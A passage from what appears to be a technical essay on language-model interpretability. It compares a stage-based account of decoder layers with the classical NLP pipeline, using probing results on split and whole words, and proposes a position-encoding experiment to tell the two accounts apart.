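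A probe could test both on the same words. Li and Subramani used the last piece of every split word, so the test would only require plotting split and whole words separately. If the stage account is right, lemma scores for split words in a decoder should start lower at layer 0 and rise over the first few layers, while scores for whole words should be high from the start. The same curve would be less informative for BERT, because BERT can join a word's pieces at any of their positions.

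The two accounts also differ on the middle layers, though they are easy to confuse because both can seem to describe the construction of meaning. The pipeline account places entity types and semantic roles there. The stage account places feature engineering there, but that term doesn't specify any linguistic properties or their order. For instance, the repeated-name signal in GPT-2 is such a feature but doesn't correspond to any step of the pipeline.

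*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) notes that linguists disagree about how separate syntax and semantics are. The generative tradition largely treats syntax as autonomous, while functionalist approaches see the two as closely entangled. On the functionalist view, finding both at the same depth in a decoder would be no surprise, and a model that didn't follow the pipeline order could still have linguistic structure.

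The classical pipeline has no counterpart to the last two stages of the decoder account, because it ends with an analysis of the text, while a decoder still has to choose a token. BERT's top layers also turn towards recovering tokens, so the gap isn't only a difference between encoders and decoders. The decline in the decoders' lemma scores may be part of the same shift, as information about the next word replaces information about the current one. But the decline starts well before the midpoint, where Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction, so it doesn't mark that boundary.

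The stage account doesn't explain which linguistic information the model extracts or why coreference should take more layers than tagging. It and the classical pipeline could therefore both be true, with a loose version of the pipeline running in the middle of the network. If so, labels that depend on whole words should become readable later in decoders with learned absolute positions than in decoders of equal depth with rotary encoding, because learned-position decoders generally need more layers to join word pieces. Labels that are already readable from a whole-word token, such as most inflections, should become readable at the same depth in both. The models in Li and Subramani's collection include both types of position encoding, but they also differ in size and training data. A clean test would train two decoders that differ only in position encoding and run the same edge probes on both.
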